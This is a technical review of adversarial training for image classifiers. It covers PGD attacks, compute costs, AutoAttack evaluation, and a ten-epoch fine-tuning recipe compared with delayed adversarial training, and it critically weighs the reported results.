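# Adversarial fine-tuning of standard-trained models: how much compute it saves and how robust the result is

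## Adversarial training, its price, and the idea of starting from ordinary weights

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer the same when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. It is the most popular defence of its kind for image classifiers, but one pass over the training data takes several times the computation of an ordinary pass. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to reduce this computation by starting with a network already trained in the ordinary way and giving it only a few passes of adversarial training.

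### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. In the best-known illustration of how easily that answer changes, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern of noise too weak for a person to see to a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture. An input altered to cause such a mistake is an adversarial example, and the alteration is a perturbation, written $\delta$.

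The definition needs a limit on $\delta$, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image with a picture of a gibbon. The usual limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the l-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single number in the image and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs rescale these to the range from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value at once, each by up to 8 levels. A budget of only 0.007 was enough in the panda example, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

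Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift pushes the score the same way, and the total change is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move the score by about $96m$ without visibly changing any pixel.

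Random noise of the same size changes a network's output far less, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues had a network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it at 86.2%. Training therefore has to include a search for the harmful direction, which takes compute, whereas random noise takes almost none to generate.

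### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that is large when the network's answer for an image $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

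Here $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation in $S$ that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which this worst-case loss is low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. One step is

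$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

It is easiest to follow on a single colour value. Suppose the original value is 120 and the budget is 8 levels, so that anything from 112 to 128 is allowed. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125. A forward pass through the network gives the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Suppose that here it would raise it. The sign function throws away the size of the gradient and keeps only the direction, and with a step size $\alpha$ of 2 levels the value moves to 127. The next step, if the direction is still upward, gives 129, which is outside the budget. The projection $\Pi$ then sets it back to 128. All the other values in the image move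 in the same way at the same moment. (The method climbs the loss; the word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

PGD-K takes K such steps. Mądry and colleagues trained with K = 7, a step size of 2 and a budget of 8. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

After the last step, the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed image and updates the weights exactly as in ordinary training. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this update helps solve the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the gradient at the true worst case gives a valid direction for updating the weights. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still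 fell steadily. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time. This suggests that a few steps from one random start give a reasonable approximation of the maximum, at least during training.

### What an adversarial epoch costs

An epoch is one pass over the training data. For each batch of images, ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass and then moves the weights a little way against the gradient; the learning rate sets how far. Adversarial training first builds the perturbations, and every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. With K steps, each batch needs K+1 passes in each direction, K for the attack and one for the update. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) and *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) both give this count. One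 standard-epoch equivalent is the compute used by one ordinary epoch, so an epoch of PGD-7 training takes about 8 units and an epoch of PGD-10 about 11.

Measured training times are somewhat lower than the rule predicts. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with a predicted 8. On CIFAR-100, two-step training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with a predicted 3.

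*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the likely reason that measured training times fall below the K+1 rule. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes because it must calculate gradients for the weights. An attack step needs only the gradient for the image, so its backward pass takes about as much as one. An ordinary update is therefore equivalent to three forward passes and an attack step to two, so PGD-K training takes (2K+3)/3 times the compute of ordinary training, which is 5.7 times for K = 7 and 7.7 times for K = 10. The measured times fall between this count and K+1. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a popular variant whose loss also compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, and they count one ten-step update as 27 forward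 passes, nine times the compute of an ordinary update. K+1 is best read as a rough estimate that is somewhat high.

One way to make adversarial training faster is to use an attack that takes less compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained with a single gradient step from a random start, at about two units per epoch. Their network reached 46% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 12 minutes, while PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 51%. The single-step method is also fragile. When they raised its step size from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under attack fell to zero. Adversarial fine-tuning can instead keep the multi-step attack and cut the number of epochs.

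### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each image within a stated limit. The two can differ greatly. Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 95.0% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their PGD-7 comparison model had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Gaining that robustness lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight points, to 87.3%, and a loss of that kind is common.

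A robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so the measured figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overestimates it. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

PGD sometimes fails altogether. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to move in. One defence they examined kept 89.5% accuracy against an improved PGD attack using this loss, but 0.0% against an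 attack using a different loss. The defence's inventors had reported 31.4%.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the network is overconfident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and checks how they affect the network's scores, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

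Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published non-randomised models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 of them. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score entries. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defences. A three-point gap between two methods is not evidence that either is more robust if one paper used PGD-20 and the other AutoAttack.

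### The datasets and their usual budgets

Most of the experiments use three image collections. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes, with a tenth as many examples of each. The standard version of ImageNet has photographs in a thousand classes, and networks usually process these images at 224 pixels square. The last column of the table gives the most robust model that Croce and Hein tested on each collection at the usual budget, as of 2020.

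| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Usual l-infinity budget | AutoAttack accuracy (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 8/255 | 59.5% (89.7%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 8/255 | 28.4% (59.2%) |
| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 1,000 | 4/255 | 27.6% (63.4%) |

The ImageNet row rests on a single model. Its perturbation budget is half that of the other rows, and some work uses even less, such as the 2/255 used by Wong and colleagues. The linear argument suggests one reason for the smaller budgets, which is that a larger image gives the attacker many more values to change. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74%, using 300 million distinct synthetic training images and a very large amount of computation. CIFAR-10 is the easiest of the three datasets, but this was still far below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary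 networks, which is close to 100%.

### Starting from ordinary weights

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. Pre-training is the long first training run that produces a checkpoint, often on a large general collection of images. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from that checkpoint, typically shorter and with a smaller learning rate. Standard checkpoints, which come from networks trained only on unaltered data, are free to download for nearly every common architecture. Adversarial training from scratch starts from random weights instead, so the network must learn everything, including what a standard network has already learned about recognizing cats and trucks. Each epoch takes several times as much compute as an epoch of standard training. The question is how much of this training a developer can skip by starting from a standard checkpoint.

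*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) argues that nearly all of the usual adversarial training can be dropped, and reports better robustness than full-length adversarial training with an eighth to a tenth of the computation. Its method, short adversarial fine-tuning, runs about one to ten epochs of adversarial training from a standard checkpoint. Clean initialisation also starts from a standard checkpoint but runs adversarial training for its ordinary length of tens or hundreds of epochs. It saves little or no computation, so it is useful only if the final network is better. Evidence that ordinary weights are a good starting point for a long run therefore doesn't show that a short run is enough.

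The fine-tuning data also matter. Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset that the network had already learned, so only the perturbations were new. Many developers instead have a network pre-trained on ImageNet and a small collection of, say, medical scans. Such a network needs a new output layer, and it has to learn the new classes and resistance to perturbations at the same time, often from few images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this case with 40 pre-trained networks and six datasets, fine-tuning for either 5 or 50 epochs. Some of the 40 were robust checkpoints, which had already been adversarially trained. A short run from one of those may seem to need little compute only because somebody else has already done most of the training.

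## The ten-epoch recipe and its reported results

Jeddi and colleagues at the University of Waterloo released their method in December 2020 and a shorter workshop version in 2021. A developer first trains a network on unaltered images, or downloads one already trained, and then adversarially trains it with PGD for ten epochs. The learning rate rises for the first five epochs and falls for the last five. The attack and loss are standard, so an existing adversarial training program needs few changes.

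### Ordinary training, then ten adversarial epochs

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jeddi and colleagues used a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. They trained it for 200 ordinary epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of updating a network batch by batch. The learning rate started at 0.1, and they multiplied it by 0.2 after 60, 120 and 160 epochs, ending at 0.0008. For ImageNet, they skipped this stage and downloaded a standard checkpoint of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network.

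The adversarial stage replaces SGD with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. The size of a step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and only weakly on the gradient. This means an Adam rate of 0.0005 does not produce steps 200 times smaller than an SGD rate of 0.1, and a developer who prefers SGD cannot simply copy the numbers below.

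Jeddi and colleagues do not state the number of PGD steps, the attack's step size or the batch size for fine-tuning, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess them. They say PGD training usually takes 8 to 10 times as much compute as ordinary training, which by the K+1 rule would mean seven to nine steps.

### A slow start and a fast decay

The 2020 version has only a plot of the learning rate. In the workshop version, Jeddi and colleagues give the formula, where $e$ is the number of the epoch:

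$$\mathrm{LR}(e) = \begin{cases} 0.0001 \times e & \text{for } 1 \le e \le 5 \\ 0.0005 / 2^{\,e-5} & \text{for } 6 \le e \le 10 \end{cases}$$

| Epoch | Learning rate | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.00025 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.000125 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.0000625 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.00003125 | 6.3% |
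| 10 | 0.000015625 | 3.1% |

Adam's steps scale with the learning rate, so each epoch's share of the summed learning rates roughly indicates how much the weights move in that epoch. Epochs 4, 5 and 6 account for 58% of the sum. The last three epochs account for less than 6%, although every epoch takes the same amount of computation.

The slow start is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on a different kind of data. Perturbed images are a new kind of data for a network that has only seen unaltered photographs, and large early steps could destroy the features it uses to recognize those photographs. Jeddi and colleagues therefore begin with a small learning rate and raise it once training is under way so that the network adapts faster.

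The fast decay is meant to prevent overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training images more and more closely but gets worse on new ones. Jeddi and colleagues saw this when they adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a smaller 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on attacked training images rose throughout the run, but its clean and robust accuracy on test images peaked very early and then fell, and robust accuracy fell more.

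Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had described the same pattern ten months earlier in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and named it robust overfitting. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The drop was larger on ImageNet. When they continued training a publicly released robust model, its robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

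Jeddi and colleagues explain the overfitting geometrically. Ordinary training fits the correct label at a single point for each image, while adversarial training fits it everywhere in a small box around that point. The boundary between two classes then has to bend around all the boxes, and an unseen image close to the boundary may end up on the wrong side. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing but do not measure it. They accept that more training images would help, but think PGD training on a much larger dataset would take too much compute, so they adjust the learning rate instead.

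### The plateau experiment

Jeddi and colleagues support a fast decay with an experiment on step schedules, which hold the learning rate constant for a number of epochs, called a plateau, then cut it and hold it again. They adversarially fine-tuned one ordinarily trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 six times, starting from the same weights each time. The six schedules all halved the rate after each plateau, with plateaus of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 epochs.

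Longer plateaus gave higher robust accuracy on the training images but lower clean and robust accuracy on the test images. Jeddi and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of final accuracies, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

They conclude that long plateaus contribute to overfitting, but the experiment also varies something else. If the rate starts at $\eta$ and halves every $i$ epochs, the rates over a long run add up to

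$$i\eta\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2i\eta$$

This is $2\eta$ for one-epoch plateaus and $200\eta$ for hundred-epoch plateaus, so a network on the longest schedule can move about a hundred times as far from its starting weights as one on the shortest. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of adversarial training overfits less than a large amount, which a short recipe relies on, but it does not isolate the effect of the schedule's shape.

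Rice and colleagues had tested the shape of the learning-rate schedule more directly, though in training from scratch. They replaced the usual abrupt cuts in the learning rate with several smoother schedules, but robust accuracy still fell late in training under all of them, and its peak was lower than with the abrupt cuts. The most reliable remedy they found was early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. A ten-epoch run stops early by design, which probably protects the recipe from overfitting more than the shape of its learning-rate schedule does.

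None of the six schedules begins with a rising learning rate, so the plateau experiment provides no evidence about the slow start. Jeddi and colleagues report no run that begins at the peak rate of 0.0005, so their argument from forgetting is plausible but untested.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Jeddi and colleagues compare the recipe with PGD training from scratch and with four methods that reduce the attack's computation. The first is the single-step training of Wong and colleagues. The second is the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats every batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. The third is YOPO, from *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) by Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues, which runs most of the attack's steps through the network's first layer only. The fourth is ATTA, from *Efficient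 Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) by Zheng and colleagues. It saves each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch, so one new step per epoch can be enough.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wide ResNet 32-10 | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 from scratch | Wide ResNet 32-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% |
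| Free | Wide ResNet 32-10 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| Single-step | PreAct ResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| YOPO | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 86.70% | 47.98% |
| ATTA, one step | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 85.71% | 50.96% |
| Ten-epoch fine-tuning | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 88.15% | 51.7% |

The recipe gives the highest clean and robust accuracy among the adversarially trained networks in the table. It beats PGD training from scratch by 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 5.9 points of robust accuracy, and Jeddi and colleagues report that it takes less than a tenth of the training time. When they started from a network whose ordinary training had included 500,000 extra images, robust accuracy rose to 52.8%.

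Jeddi and colleagues took the other rows from earlier papers, so the networks, training settings and even the attacks differ. Most of the competing networks are slightly deeper than theirs, which if anything puts the recipe at a disadvantage, but the network used for single-step training is much smaller. Wong and colleagues also measured their 46.06% with a stricter attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts. Such differences can shift a result by a point or more. For example, Shafahi and colleagues raised free training from 46.8% to 48.0%, matching YOPO, by switching to a Wide ResNet 34-10, using a larger batch and repeating each batch ten times instead of eight.

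The recipe's lead over ATTA is only 0.7 points, which could be chance, because a robust accuracy near 50% measured on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point. Jeddi and colleagues also list only the one-step version of ATTA, the weakest of three that Zheng and colleagues published for this kind of training. ATTA reached 52.6% robust accuracy with three attack steps per batch and 54.3% with ten, both above the recipe's 51.7%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 85.4% and 83.8% against the recipe's 88.15%.

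The paper also reports no ten-epoch run from random weights, which would have shown how much the standard checkpoint contributes. An experiment by Wong and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Their PreAct ResNet-18, trained from scratch with PGD-7 and a learning rate that rose and then fell linearly, reached 45% robust accuracy in ten epochs. The recipe's figure is nearly seven points higher, but it comes from a larger network and a weaker test attack, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the standard checkpoint.

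### The missing early-stopped baseline

The PGD row in the table is a weak baseline for training from scratch, because its network had probably trained well past its best point. Rice and colleagues trained the recipe's architecture, a Wide ResNet 28-10, from scratch with ordinary PGD training and kept the best checkpoint, which Jeddi and colleagues did not do for comparison. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 57.7%. The recipe's 51.7% is about halfway between that and the table's 45.84%.

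Rice and colleagues chose that checkpoint by its score on the test images, which inflates the reported result, though probably only slightly. When they instead chose a PreAct ResNet-18 checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from the training set, robust accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than with the best checkpoint on the test set.

The recipe's ten epochs from a standard checkpoint gave a more robust network than a long run that had overfitted, but a less robust one than a long run stopped at the right time. Jeddi and colleagues cite neither the work on this overfitting nor AutoAttack, although both had appeared by March 2020.

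They measured their own models' robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack and report one figure per model, with no spread over repeated runs. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of six points, since Shafahi and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.2 points in robust accuracy when they repeated one of their free training runs five times. The choice of attack matters more. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to models of the kind in the table, YOPO fell from a reported 48.0% to 44.8%, single-step training from 46.1% to 43.2%, and free training from 46.2% to 41.5%. A similar loss would reduce the recipe's robust accuracy to roughly 47% to 49%. The baselines would fall too, so the recipe might keep its lead, but PGD-20 results alone can't show whether it would.

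### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On the two harder datasets, the gain is mostly in clean accuracy. The table lists Jeddi and colleagues' results at a test budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 82.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD from scratch | Wide ResNet 32-10 | 60.00% | 22.50% |
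| CIFAR-100 | PGD from scratch | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 62.00% | 20.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free | Wide ResNet 32-10 | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning at 8/255 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 68.15% | 23.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning at 10/255 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 66.57% | 25.12% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 76.04% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | PGD from scratch | ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 45.0% |
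| ImageNet | Free | ResNet-50 | 64.5% | 43.5% |
| ImageNet | Single-step | ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 43.5% |
| ImageNet | ATTA | ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 43.0% |

For CIFAR-100, but not for CIFAR-10, Jeddi and colleagues also list PGD training from scratch on the same Wide ResNet 28-10 that they fine-tuned. The recipe beats that network by 6.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 points in robust accuracy. Free training, however, has a higher robust accuracy, 25.9% against the recipe's 23.3%. Jeddi and colleagues narrowed that gap by fine-tuning with a larger perturbation budget, 10/255, while still testing at 8/255. This raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points, but free training kept a small lead. Even with the smaller budget and the slow start, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by nearly 14 points from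 the ordinary network's 82%.

On ImageNet, the recipe reaches 43.0% robust accuracy, compared with 45.0% for full PGD training, while its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher. Its robust accuracy is the lowest of the five adversarially trained networks. These results do not fit the abstract's claim that the method outperforms earlier ones in both accuracy and robustness on all three datasets. Jeddi and colleagues are more careful when discussing the ImageNet results, calling the robustness "comparable". They also reached 50.5% robust accuracy by starting from a different checkpoint, which had been trained on about a billion additional images.

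It is unclear where the ImageNet figures for PGD training come from. Jeddi and colleagues cite only the original method by Mądry and colleagues, and both accuracies are round numbers. The ATTA figure is slightly high because it comes from a ten-step attack, and Zheng and colleagues measured 43.5% for the same network under 100 steps. With that correction, free training, single-step training and ATTA all have about 43.5% robust accuracy. The recipe's robust accuracy is half a point lower than theirs and its clean accuracy is 5 to 9 points higher, a trade many developers would accept.

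## When to switch to adversarial examples, and why the learning rate decides

The ten-epoch recipe begins adversarial training only after ordinary training has finished. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, begin it partway through a single run. Their method, delayed adversarial training, uses unaltered images up to a chosen epoch S and PGD examples from then on. It roughly halved training time on CIFAR-10 with little or no loss of robust accuracy, but it failed when the switch came late. They concluded that adversarial training cannot start from a fully trained network, yet the ten-epoch recipe starts from one. The late switches probably failed because the learning rate was already very low by then.

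### Attacks from early in training

A network's random starting weights are far from their final values, so a perturbation that raises the loss early in training may do little to the finished network. Gupta and colleagues therefore suspected that early attacks waste compute. To check, they adversarially trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10 and used its weights from earlier epochs to generate attacks on the test images. The finished network classified the attacks from early epochs almost as accurately as clean images. The attacks became much more harmful around the first cut in the learning rate, when the weights began to settle. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern.

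This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack built for one network usually works less well against another. One of their robust networks had 49.7% accuracy when PGD used that network's own weights, but 69.4% when PGD used a separately trained robust copy and 86.7% when it used an ordinary copy. Early versions of a network also differ from the finished one, so attacks built on them might transfer poorly even if training on those attacks was useful at the time. A better test would leave out the early attacks and compare the finished networks.

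### Choosing the switching epoch

The simplest version fixes S in advance. With S = 0 the method is adversarial training from scratch, and a larger S saves more compute. Gupta and colleagues also give an automatic rule. After each ordinary epoch $i$, the program compares that epoch's training loss $L_i$ with the average over the previous $W$ epochs, and it switches once the two differ by at most $D$ percent:

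$$\left|L_i - \bar{L}\right| \le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar{L}, \qquad \bar{L} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{W} L_{i-k}$$

Suppose $W$ is 5, $D$ is 5 and the average loss over the last five epochs is 0.100. The switch happens if the current loss is between 0.095 and 0.105. When the loss falls by a steady $r$ percent per epoch, the average is about $r(W+1)/2$ percent above the current loss, so the switch happens only when $r$ is below roughly $2D/(W+1)$, or about 1.7 in this example.

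The rule needs no extra computation, since training produces these losses anyway. But it replaces one setting with two, and Gupta and colleagues tuned both by experiment. It also ignores the learning rate. The loss can level off before or after a learning-rate cut, but they advise switching before any cut, once clean accuracy has levelled off.

### Accuracy and hours

For CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues trained for 155 epochs with SGD and PGD-10 at a budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1. For the Wide ResNet they divided it by ten after epochs 100, 105 and 150, and for the smaller networks after epochs 100 and 150. They also tried stopping each run early.

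| Network | Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | From scratch | 14.7 | 86.8% | 48.5% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | Delayed | 7.8 | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | From scratch, stopped early | 10.9 | 87.1% | 49.2% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10 | Delayed, stopped early | 4.1 | 87.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | From scratch | 6.8 | 75.2% | 41.0% |
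| ResNet-50 | Delayed | 3.7 | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-18 | From scratch | 2.5 | 73.8% | 37.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Delayed | 1.6 | 72.8% | 40.4% |

The training times indicate roughly when the Wide ResNet switched to adversarial examples. Ordinary training for 155 epochs took 2.2 hours, or 0.85 minutes per epoch, compared with 5.7 minutes for an adversarial epoch. Saving 6.9 hours therefore requires replacing about 85 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones. By the same calculation, the 4.1-hour run had only about 30 adversarial epochs.

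Delayed training saves time more consistently than it improves robustness. On CIFAR-100, it took 42% to 46% less time and left robust accuracy unchanged, while clean accuracy rose by about two points. On MNIST, it saved only 14% of the time. The best CIFAR-10 result held up under a 100-step attack, with 51.2% accuracy for delayed training and 47.4% for training from scratch, both stopped early. Gupta and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

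Much of the lead of 53.6% over 49.2% comes from a poor stopping rule. Gupta and colleagues stopped a run once the loss on clean test images had levelled off after the first learning-rate cut. That rule does not track robust accuracy, and it uses the test set to make a training decision. The full-length run by Rice and colleagues, with the same architecture and also a ten-step attack, ended with almost the same robust accuracy as Gupta and colleagues' 48.5%, but its best checkpoint had reached 56.8%. Delayed training therefore beats a run that has overfitted but falls about three points short of one stopped at its best checkpoint. It is still much faster, because that checkpoint needed just over 100 adversarial epochs, which would take nearly ten hours on Gupta and colleagues' machine.

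### Why the late switches failed

Gupta and colleagues tried six switching epochs on the Wide ResNet: 55, 65, 75, 85, 102 and 120. The four networks that switched before the first learning rate cut performed better than the one trained adversarially throughout. The two that switched after the cut had lower clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose quickly after the switch in all six, but it levelled off at a lower value in the two that switched late.

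For each switch, the table gives the sum of the learning rates over the remaining epochs, which roughly measures how far the weights could still move.

| Switch after epoch | Adversarial epochs left | Learning rate just after the switch | Sum of remaining learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.60 |
| 65 | 90 | 0.1 | 3.60 |
| 75 | 80 | 0.1 | 2.60 |
| 85 | 70 | 0.1 | 1.60 |
| 102 | 53 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
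| 120 | 35 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Moving the switch from epoch 85 to epoch 102 reduces the number of adversarial epochs by a quarter and the sum of learning rates by a factor of 21. The later switch still leaves 53 adversarial epochs, five times as many as the ten-epoch recipe has, so a shortage of epochs can't explain the failure.

Gupta and colleagues give the same reason, that a lower learning rate stops the network from adapting to the new examples. They also rule out training an ordinary network to convergence before switching, but that conclusion holds only if the learning rate stays low after the switch. Jeddi and colleagues raised it again after fully training an ordinary network, and 10 adversarial epochs gave 88.15% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues' best delayed network, which had the same architecture and also faced a 20-step attack, reached almost the same accuracy,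 87.9% and 51.9%, with 30 adversarial epochs after partial ordinary training.

Full convergence alone therefore does not prevent a successful switch. The evidence strongly suggests that the learning rate makes the difference, but does not prove it, because the two groups also used different optimizers and schedules. Neither group repeated the switch at epoch 120 with the learning rate set back to 0.1, which would settle the question. Gupta and colleagues came closest on MNIST, where they trained with Adam and reset both its learning rate and its running averages at the switch. Delayed training reached 91.9% robust accuracy, against 91.4% for adversarial training from scratch, but MNIST is too easy a dataset to settle the question.

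How much the weights have to move also depends on what the network has already learned. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained on single-step attacks instead of clean images for 70 epochs, then switched to PGD and stopped at epoch 78. The learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 50 and dropped again at epoch 75, so the weights could move even less during the PGD phase than after Gupta and colleagues' switch at epoch 102. A PreAct ResNet-18 still reached 53.1% robust accuracy in 41 minutes, compared with 51.7% in 166 minutes for PGD training from scratch. Both figures are averages over five runs under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. The PGD baseline was also stopped early, which makes this a fairer comparison than Gupta and colleagues'. PGD only had to refine the robustness that the network had gained in the single-step phase.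 A network trained only on clean images has almost none, so it probably needs a higher learning rate.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Keeping the learning rate high throughout doesn't solve the problem either, because robust accuracy usually improves sharply when the rate falls. Robust overfitting comes from training too long at the low rate. Rice and colleagues measured it on four datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table compares the best checkpoint's robust accuracy on the test set with the average over the last five epochs. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

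| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

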